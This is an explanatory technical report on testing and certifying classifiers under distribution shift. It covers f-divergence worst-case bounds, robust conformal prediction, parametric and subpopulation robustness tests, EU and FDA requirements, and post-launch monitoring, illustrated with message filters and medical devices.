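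Using group labels to choose a checkpoint helps most when a method's worst-group accuracy swings widely during training. If the swings in the DORO experiments on CelebA were random and independent, choosing the best of ten checkpoints would put chi-square training about 29 points above its own average, and ordinary training only about 13. A developer with a labelled validation set can benefit from this, but already knows the groups and could use group DRO, which did far better in most of these comparisons. Without group labels, the developer has no reliable way to find the best checkpoint. Zhai and colleagues' 2022 results also suggest that the radius may not matter if training continues until the network fits every example.

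The strength of the baseline matters most for tabular data. On the five data sets, CVaR's worst-group accuracy is 1 point higher than the ordinary network's but slightly lower than XGBoost's, so CVaR looks helpful only when compared with the network. Chi-square training does beat XGBoost, by nearly 2 points. But TabPFN, with no robust training and no adaptation, matches chi-square training's worst-group accuracy (48%) and has a mean group accuracy almost 4 points higher. A company with tabular data and a few hours to work on it would probably gain more from trying a better ordinary model than from robust training.

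## What does a worst-case certificate over an f-divergence ball say about a classifier?

A company that trains its filter in the ordinary way can still use an f-divergence ball afterwards to bound how badly the filter could do after a shift. A certificate here means a proven upper bound on the error rate for every distribution in the ball. When the loss counts errors, the best such bound is Q(p), the worst-case error from the earlier sections, which anyone can calculate from the test error and the radius. The bound is valid, but by the theorem that Hu and colleagues proved, it only restates the test error and gives the company no new reason to prefer one filter to another.

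### Certifying a filter from its test errors

Suppose a filter makes 10 errors on 1,000 test messages, an error rate p of 1%. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, the worst-case bound p + √(p(1 − p)) is about 11%.

That calculation treats the test error as exact. With 10 errors in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval is little more than one percentage point wide, but the corresponding worst-case errors run from 7% to 15%, so the company should quote 15%.

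The slope of Q(p) explains the amplification. Aigner-Horev and colleagues calculate it for chi-square as

1 + √(2ρ) × (1 − 2p) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

At ρ = 0.5 the slope is 2.3 for an error rate of 10%, 5.9 for 1% and 51 for 0.01%. The adversary can give rare errors more weight because they make up little of the data. Each error gets a weight of about 4 when the error rate is 10% and about 11 when it is 1%. Any errors that the test set missed get the same large weight.

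If the filter makes no errors on 1,000 test messages, the formula gives a worst-case bound of 0%, but the true error rate could still be 0.3%, for which the worst-case error is 5.8%. To certify a worst-case error of 1% at this radius, the company would need about 31,000 test messages without a mistake, compared with about 300 to show that the ordinary error rate is below 1%.

When test sets differ in size, a classifier with a higher observed error can have a lower certificate. A second filter with 1,200 errors on 100,000 messages has a higher observed error than the first, 1.2%, but its certificate is only about 12% because its test set is larger. The upper confidence limits on ordinary error, 1.3% for the second filter and 1.8% for the first, already rank the filters in the same order as their certificates.

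### The smallest harmful shift

The company could instead decide that it can tolerate an error rate of at most 20%, and ask how large a shift would push the filter that far. The derivation of Q(p) already contains the answer. For chi-square, the smallest divergence that raises the error rate from p to q is

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

The smallest shift that raises a filter's error rate to 20% has a divergence of about 0.24 if the filter starts with 5% errors, and about 0.056 if it starts with 10%. The first filter can withstand a shift more than four times as large, entirely because its error rate is lower. For any tolerance q above both error rates, the more accurate filter needs a larger shift to reach q.

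Doubling the share of Spanish messages from 10% to 20% also has a divergence of 0.056, but the second filter's error rate reaches 20% only if the shift doubles the share of messages it misclassifies.

### When the loss has more than two values

The smallest-shift question becomes more informative when losses vary. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) define a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises its average loss to a threshold y. They argue that people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible radius. They compare this approach with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which was convincing partly because an unrecorded factor would have to be unrealistically strong to explain the link.

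Stability has a dual formula with a single unknown:

stability = maximum over λ of { λy − ln E_P[exp(λ × cost)] }

The exponential weights large costs more heavily, so two systems with the same average cost can differ in stability. In one simulation, Namkoong and colleagues compared ways of scheduling jobs in a queue, where the cost of a job grew with the square of its waiting time. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had an average cost of 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple rule based on waiting costs and service speeds. But the simple rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 compared with 0.225, and it held up better when they simulated changes in how fast jobs arrived or how fast the server worked.

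Their second example is a classifier that uses 396 facts about low-income people in a US health survey to predict whether each person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. If they had measured stability by scoring each prediction as right or wrong, the most accurate model would automatically have been rated the most stable. Instead, they assumed that only the distribution of ten core variables, such as employment and years of education, would change. They then used the average error among people with the same values of these variables, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

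The table compares their results with the smallest KL shift calculated from the error rates alone. The threshold is a 44% error rate, about three times that of the most accurate model.

| Model | Test error | Smallest shift, from error rate alone | Stability to changes in core variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
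| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

LightGBM has the lowest error rate by a small margin but ranks last on the restricted measure. When Namkoong and colleagues tested the models, which were trained on 2015 data, on surveys up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate while the other two stayed about as accurate as before. LightGBM had relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of that variable had changed a lot.

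This is a good result for the restricted measure, though it comes from only one data set. The measure rated logistic regression well above the random forest, yet the two did about equally well in later years. Because nobody observes the average error directly, a separate model had to estimate it for each classifier.

Stability also becomes harder to estimate as the threshold rises, because it depends on rarer and larger losses. For losses with roughly exponential tails, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n when the threshold is twice the mean. At four times the mean, it shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this slowdown.

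Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, similarly look for the smallest KL shift that would bring a statistical estimate to zero, where its sign could change. The s-value is exp(−divergence) for that shift, so a value near 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning.

On Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that give the same regression slope and p-value, the s-values were 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. When only the distribution of the input could change, the first fell to 0 but the second stayed at 0.63. The s-value therefore detected a difference that the usual statistics did not, and the restricted version showed which kind of shift mattered.

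An s-value computed from counted errors would add no information beyond the error rate. If each correct prediction scores +1 and each error −1, the average score reaches zero at an error rate of 50%, and the s-value is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate before the shift. Every classifier with a 10% error rate therefore has an s-value of 0.6.

### A certificate for black-box models

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives certificates for large networks without using their internal details. It measures shifts by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities that two distributions give to each example. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no examples, and its square is an f-divergence. The paper's general bound requires only the loss's average,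 variance and maximum possible value.

For counted errors, with h as the Hellinger radius and s = h²(2 − h²), the bound is

p + 2(1 − h²)√(s p(1 − p)) + s(1 − 2p)

This holds when h² is at most 1 − √p. The earlier two-weight argument gives exactly this formula, so the bound is the true worst case and the collapse applies in full. The table gives some values. Doubling the share of Spanish messages from 10% to 20% corresponds to an h of about 0.1.

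| Test error | Certificate at h = 0.1 | Certificate at h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 32.4% |

A Hellinger ball can include inputs that the test data lack, which KL and chi-square balls exclude, so even a filter with no errors on the test data has a positive error bound. This makes the certificate more useful in practice, since most deployments involve some new inputs.

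Weber and colleagues computed Hellinger certificates for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The ImageNet model was EfficientNet-B7, a large network for its time. The certificates account for the finite size of the test sets and hold with 99% probability. Earlier certificates based on Wasserstein distances needed limits on how sharply a network's loss could change, which are hard to calculate for large networks. In a small synthetic comparison, the Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate barely changed.

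To test how loose the bounds were, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 class mixes from CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some with previously absent classes. All the error rates stayed within the bounds, usually by a clear margin. Random mixes rarely come close to the worst case, and the ball also allows shifts other than changes in class mix.

In another test, the worst case did happen. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the classifier learned to sort them by colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong, a mixture with 10% swapped digits has a 10% error rate. The mixture's Hellinger distance from the training data is about 0.23, and at that distance the certificate for a classifier with no errors is also exactly 10%.

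The collapse also applies to AUC, the probability that a model scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, because AUC is an average of right-or-wrong outcomes too. It doesn't apply to the smooth loss that Weber and colleagues also certified, because the variance of that loss matters separately.

### Prediction sets

Some classifiers return a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with, say, 95% probability. Conformal prediction is a common way to build such sets. The developer scores how badly each possible label fits the input, and uses held-out data to find the threshold that 95% of the correct labels score below. For a new input, the set includes every label that scores below the threshold. The 95% guarantee holds if the new data come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but it can fail after a shift.

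*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantee to every distribution in an f-divergence ball. For any fixed threshold, a set either contains the correct label or misses it, so the adversary again needs only two weights, one for each case. The robust threshold is provably an ordinary threshold at a stricter level, which depends only on the divergence, the radius and the target. The table gives that level for chi-square.

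| Radius ρ | Level needed for 90% coverage | Level needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The adjustment is the same for every classifier, so the collapse applies in this respect. The adjustment can also require a lot of data. With fewer than about 440 held-out examples, the method cannot reach the last level in the table, so it has to include every label.

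But the collapse doesn't apply to the size of prediction sets. One model might have the smallest sets at 95% and another at 99%, if the first is usually precise but occasionally very wrong. A developer who compares average set sizes at 99% may therefore have good reason to choose a different model.

Cauchois and colleagues also propose ways to choose the radius. One method draws random directions in the input space and, along each, looks for the slice of held-out data where the prediction sets miss most often, considering only slices that contain at least a fixed share of the data. It then picks a threshold that gives the target coverage on the worst slice in most directions, and calculates the matching radius. A faster version uses regression to find a single direction in which the scores rise. Two classifiers with the same overall miss rate can get different radii if their misses cluster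 differently, but this difference comes from the slices rather than from the ball itself.

They tested these methods on new versions of standard image datasets, which other researchers had built by following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 labels instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet labels instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more labels for every method of choosing the radius, and weren't much larger. This is encouraging, but the methods assume that future shifts will resemble variation in the held-out data.

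Later work applies the same idea to different sets of shifts. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in labelling, which allows smaller prediction sets than guarding against both at once. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust prediction sets to safe planning. The collapse also applies to total variation, where the adjustment is especially simple because a radius of 0.05 can lower coverage by at most five percentage points.

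Methods with the same overall coverage can also miss different examples. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that all the methods it compared reached 90% coverage in simulations with shifted inputs. Its own methods covered hard examples more often than the others did, using larger prediction sets for hard examples and smaller ones for easy examples.

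### Certificates for single inputs

Researchers also use "certificate" for a guarantee about a single input. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as a slightly altered input that changes the classifier's answer. In a well-known case, a faint pattern of noise makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. A per-input certificate proves that no alteration up to a given size can change the answer for a particular image or message.

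A certificate over an f-divergence ball does not imply a per-input certificate, or vice versa. A filter could have a 1% test error and a valid certificate of 11% worst-case error over a chi-square ball even if an attacker could flip its answer on any message by changing one letter. The altered messages are new inputs, and distributions that include them lie outside the ball. Conversely, a filter that labels every message harmless passes every per-input test because its answer never changes, but it misses every harmful message.

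*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies training with a combined distance that lets the adversary both alter and reweight inputs.

A Hellinger certificate covers new messages only if they make up a limited share of the total. If an attacker replaces 2% of messages with new ones, the Hellinger distance is about 0.1, so the 5.7% error bound for a filter with a 1% error rate still holds. The certificate gives no useful bound if the attacker replaces every message, because the distance is then 1.

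### Tying the radius to a real shift

A certificate bounds a classifier's error rate only for shifts within a chosen radius. For the filter whose true error rate may be 1.8%, the chi-square certificate is 3.7% at ρ = 0.01, 15% at ρ = 0.5, 44% at ρ = 5 and 100% from about ρ = 27. The company can therefore get almost any number by choosing the radius. It can treat 15% as a bound on next year's error rate only if there is reason to think that next year's shift will be no larger than 0.5.

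The company could set the radius by measuring a past shift. Suppose it compares this year's messages with last year's and finds that Spanish has risen from 10% to 20%, a chi-square divergence of 0.056. It then breaks the messages down by region and finds that all the growth came from one region, which used to send half of the Spanish messages. Spanish messages from that region have risen from 5% to 15% of all messages, and the divergence is now 0.106. For a filter with a 10% error rate, the certified worst-case error rises from 20% to 24%.

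Splitting the data into finer categories never lowers the divergence. Estimates based on broad categories are therefore lower bounds on the true divergence, but a valid certificate needs an upper bound.

Comparing individual messages doesn't work either. Almost every message is unique, so two samples have hardly any in common, and a naive comparison would give the largest possible distance even if nothing had changed. Rare new inputs can instead make the estimate too small. Even one Portuguese message in a million makes the chi-square divergence infinite if there were none before, but a sample of 1,000 messages would almost certainly contain none.

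More sophisticated estimators exist, but Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data largely an open problem. *ODD* (2025), which estimates a model's performance on unlabelled data after a shift, also notes that divergences are usually too hard to estimate for the theoretical bounds to be directly useful. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared its own method with the chi-square version on altered MNIST and ImageNet images. Both methods maintained their coverage, but the chi-square method's coverage was very sensitive to the radius, which had to be tuned by trial and error.

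Unlabelled messages also reveal only changes in the inputs, so the company needs labelled messages from the new deployment to detect a change in labelling. With those, it can measure the new error rate directly and no longer needs a certificate for that deployment.

Labelled data from past deployments can still help set the radius. By the smallest-shift formula, a shift that raises an error rate from p to q has a chi-square divergence of at least (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The miss rate of the ordinary prediction sets rose from 10% to 20% on the new ImageNet images, which implies a divergence of at least 0.056, and from 5% to 12% on CIFAR-10, which implies at least 0.052. The true divergences could be far larger, or infinite.

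For counted errors, this lower limit is also the smallest radius whose certificate would have covered the result. A company that has seen one filter's error rate rise from 10% to 20% could therefore use a radius of 0.056 for a new filter with a 5% error rate, and get a certificate of about 12%. This figure depends on the assumption that the next shift will increase the new filter's errors no more, after allowing for its different error rate, than the last shift increased the old filter's. If the new filter's errors are concentrated in a group that is about to grow quickly, the assumption fails, and the company could not tell this from the certificate.

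## How should a deployed classifier's robustness to shift be tested?

The most useful tests measure how a classifier's error rate responds to each specific change it is likely to meet. These tests can distinguish between two classifiers with the same accuracy, which the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball can't do. But they can miss changes that nobody thought of, so a company also needs to test on data from places or periods it didn't train on and keep measuring after launch.

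### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act has special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are on a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and others are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The message filter would probably fall outside both categories. The rule on robustness, published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in its environment.

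Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the matching official standard, so what counts as an adequate robustness test will probably depend in practice on the missing standards.

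The US Food and Drug Administration gives more specific advice to makers of medical devices that use AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups defined by sex, age, race, disease, site and equipment and, where the risk justifies it, check how the device performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". The guidance is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising it among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

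Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a set of shifts, a divergence or a radius. The FDA's recommendations on data, validation and monitoring mention many kinds of change, such as new patient populations and different equipment, but they do not specify a divergence either. A manufacturer could report an f-divergence certificate, but it would not replace the results for each site and subgroup.

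### Two filters with the same accuracy

Suppose users dictate a fifth of the company's messages and type the rest. The company can choose between two filters that each misclassify 10% of messages overall. The even filter has the same error rate on both kinds of message. The uneven filter misclassifies half of the dictated messages and none of the typed ones.

The company then adds a microphone button to its app, and the share of dictated messages grows from a fifth to half. The error rates within each kind of message stay the same.

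| | Even filter | Uneven filter |
|---|---|---|
| Error on dictated messages | 10% | 50% |
| Error on typed messages | 10% | 0% |
| Overall error before the change | 10% | 10% |
| Overall error after the change | 10% | 25% |
| Worst case over a chi-square ball, ρ = 0.28 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Worst case over a chi-square ball, ρ = 0.5 | 40% | 40% |

The change in the mix of messages has a chi-square divergence of 0.28, so the smaller ball is just large enough to include it. Even so, the worst-case errors are identical, as they would be for any other f-divergence or radius. If the adversary could change only the share of dictated messages, the worst-case errors at ρ = 0.28 would be 10% and 25%, the same as the errors after the change.

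Reporting only overall accuracy has the same weakness, since both filters are 90% accurate. The company can tell them apart by counting errors separately for dictated and typed messages. In a test set of 1,000 messages, about 200 would be dictated. The uneven filter would get about 100 of those wrong and the even filter about 20, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Robustness is harder to test in small subgroups. If a medical device has a 10% error rate in a subgroup and the test includes 20 patients from it, there is a 12% chance that the device makes no errors on them. The FDA doesn't ask for enough patients to give statistically reliable results in every subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

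Counting errors by group works well when the company knows which group will grow. Other tests can handle more complicated changes.

| Test | What the tester supplies | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | labelled data, the variable whose behaviour may change, the variables it depends on, and limits on the change | the most harmful change within the limits, and the loss it causes |
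| Worst subpopulation | labelled data, variables that may change, variables to hold fixed, and a group size | the worst-performing group of that size, and its average loss |
| Held-out sites or periods | labelled data from places or times not used in training | a separate error rate for each |

### Changing one named mechanism

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) presents a test in which only a specified part of the process that generates the data can change. In the main example, a classifier predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the part that changes is how readily doctors order a laboratory test.

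Half of the patients have the disease. Doctors order the test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses both the result and whether a doctor ordered the test, since an order is itself a sign of disease.

With enough training data, such a classifier calls every untested patient healthy, and calls a tested patient sick if the result is above −1. The threshold is low because being sent for the test is already evidence of disease.

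| Patients | Share of all patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 37% | 7% |
| Sick, not tested | 13% | 100% |
| Healthy, tested | 13% | 69% |
| Healthy, not tested | 37% | 0% |

The overall error rate is 25.2%. Suppose the hospital changes its testing policy. Thams and colleagues represent this by adding a number δ to every patient's log-odds of being tested. The odds are the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Setting δ to −2 divides everyone's odds of a test by about seven. The share of patients who are sick and the relationship between disease and test results stay the same.

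The table gives the error rate at several values of δ, along with a quick estimate explained below.

| δ | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Error rate | Quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 30.8% | 35.2% |

A small increase in testing lowers the error rate slightly, to 24.9% at δ = 0.5. A large increase raises it, and a cut raises it more than an equal increase does. Thams and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured cross-entropy. If δ stays between −2 and 2, the worst-case error rate is 39%.

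The shift to δ = −2 has a chi-square divergence of 0.33. The worst-case error over the full ball of that radius is 61%, because the adversary can also give extra weight to the tested patients whose results happened to mislead the classifier, which a change in testing policy can't do.

The named test can also reverse a ranking. A second classifier might ignore the significance of the test order and call tested patients sick only if the result is above 0. Its error rate is 28.9%, so it would not rank above the first classifier under any f-divergence ball. But if the hospital plans to expand testing and δ could end up anywhere between 0 and 2, the second classifier's error rate never exceeds 28.9% over that range, while the first one's reaches 30.8%.

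### Searching many mechanisms at once

A tester with a single δ can reweight the data for each value and plot the results, but with dozens of adjustable numbers, the worst combination is hard to find, and estimates from heavily reweighted data can be very noisy. Thams and colleagues instead estimate the slope and curvature of the average loss near δ = 0 and find the worst shift under the resulting quadratic approximation. The last column of the table above shows this estimate. It is accurate for small shifts and too high for large ones, but it correctly identifies a cut in testing as the worst case.

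One test of the method used a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic photographs of faces. The shifts could alter 31 probabilities, such as how often older women are bald. Over 100 simulated test sets, the method found shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with its predicted accuracy of 86.3%. A search using reweighted data took about 200 times as long and found less damaging shifts, which left accuracy at 88.9%.

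The search also shows what a classifier relies on. One shift it found raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%, which suggests that the classifier used both as cues. Thams and colleagues also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and none reduced accuracy as much, so testing only random shifts would have overstated the classifier's robustness.

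The method needs only the loss on each test example, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the model. But the data must record the variable that changes and the variables it depends on. The method reweights existing examples, so it can't cover messages in a new language or a new kind of photograph of the same people. Someone has to choose the mechanism and the limits, and Thams and colleagues warn that a poor choice can create false confidence.

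### Finding the worst subpopulation

The tester can be less specific about how a variable will change. In the method from *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), the tester lists which variables may change and which must keep the same distribution, and chooses a proportion of the population. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss.

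To compare the two filters, the company could let the share of dictated messages change and set the proportion to 40%. The uneven filter's worst 40% consists of all the dictated messages and an equal number of typed ones, and its error rate on them is 25%. The even filter's error rate on its worst 40% is 10%. The company can tell the filters apart this way without predicting whether dictation will grow or shrink.

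The laboratory example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the tester holds the share of sick patients fixed, lets test orders change and sets the proportion to 20%. The method then picks the worst 20% of the sick patients and the worst 20% of the healthy ones. It can fill the sick group entirely with untested patients, since 27% of sick patients had no test, and the healthy group entirely with tested ones. The resulting 85% error rate applies only to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

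Thams and colleagues use this case to criticise the method and show that any proportion below 27% gives the same absurd policy. A larger proportion only partly fixes the problem. At 50%, the error rate is 47%, and the hospital would still test healthy patients more often than sick ones (54% against 46%). The adversary here has less freedom than in an f-divergence ball, but it can still combine changes that would never occur together.

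The method is more useful when the extreme case could happen, and a service on which users dictate every message is quite plausible. The method also describes the group it finds, and its creators suggest using that description to improve the model or to write a warning label for users. The method can't find a weakness tied to something the data don't record. If the company doesn't store which messages users dictated, and nothing else it stores is related to dictation, the two filters look the same.

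### Testing on other places and periods

Held-out sites and periods contain real shifts, so nobody has to describe the changes in advance. If staff at the new site label its data in their usual way, the test also detects changes in labelling, the main problem in most of the shifts that Liu and colleagues studied. According to the FDA, separate sites also help because a model can learn quirks of one site's data that have nothing to do with the disease, especially if different groups of patients tend to come from different sites.

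Results for each site are more informative than a single average. Suppose the company tests its two filters in three regions of equal size, where 10%, 20% and 30% of messages are dictated. The even filter's error rate is 10% in every region. The uneven filter's error rates are 5%, 10% and 15%, which also average 10%. The company can detect the uneven filter's weakness from the spread between regions, even if nobody has recorded which messages were dictated. If somebody has, the company can also see that the error rate rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of dictated messages, and can predict an error rate of 25% when half the messages are dictated.

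Testing at a few sites can't establish a classifier's worst-case performance. If a new hospital is drawn from the same pool as the three where a manufacturer tested its device, the device has a one in four chance of doing worse there than at any of the three. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 test sites. Three sites are still far better than one for exposing a model that depends on local quirks.

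Holding out a period works the same way. The company might train on messages up to June and test on those from July to December, which closely imitates deployment. But this tests only one shift, and next year's may be larger or different in kind. If dictation stayed at 20% all year, the two filters would do equally well in the test. The company also has to keep the held-out data away from the people developing the model, as the FDA recommends. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the filter until it happens to do well on that period.

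### Shifts that nobody foresaw

A defender of f-divergence balls could rightly object that named tests cover only the shifts somebody thought to name. If the company tests for changes in language and dictation, it may learn nothing about a sudden wave of messages in new slang. An f-divergence ball includes a huge number of shifts that nobody has described.

But the ball still can't help the company choose between two equally accurate filters, and the usual balls exclude the new slang if the training data lack it. Tests of named shifts can also catch failures their designers didn't anticipate. In the health-survey comparison, Namkoong and colleagues specified which variables might change but not how, and their measure still gave the worst rating to the model whose accuracy later fell most.

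A sensible approach is to test the classifier on many specific shifts and assume that the list is incomplete. The FDA similarly says of medical devices that testing before release may not completely control the risks, and that users of a highly automated device may be less likely to notice when its performance changes.

### Monitoring after launch

For these reasons the FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor their devices in use. A monitoring plan might track changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and user behaviour, and set out how the manufacturer will respond. The agency generally doesn't require such a plan in applications to market a device on the basis that it is equivalent to an existing one. It has also asked the public how to measure and manage the performance of AI devices, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*,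 a summary by the law firm Fenwick. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them according to a written plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template.

The company can do some monitoring without new labels. It can track the rising share of dictated messages each week and, if it already knows the uneven filter's error rate on each kind of message, use that share to predict the overall error rate. This stops working if the error rates within each group change, for example because dictation software starts to make different mistakes.

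Labelled samples can catch changes that nobody predicted. Suppose staff label 100 randomly chosen messages each week, and the company investigates whenever the filter got 18 or more wrong. If the true error rate stays at 10%, this happens by chance in about 1% of weeks, or once every two years. If the error rate jumps to 25%, there is a 96% chance of an alarm in the first week. A rise to 12% is much harder to detect, because it triggers the alarm in only 5% of weeks. The company could combine several weeks' results to detect small rises, but it would then detect large jumps more slowly unless it also kept the weekly alarm.

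The sample must include messages that the filter let through. If staff review only blocked messages whose senders complain, they will never see the harmful messages that the filter missed. The filter could get worse at detecting a new kind of abuse while the number of complaints stayed the same.

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected some users, and in medicine the correct label may not be known for months. A company can limit the damage by releasing the classifier to a small share of users and measuring its errors before a full launch. The EU's rules allow providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before placing them on the market.
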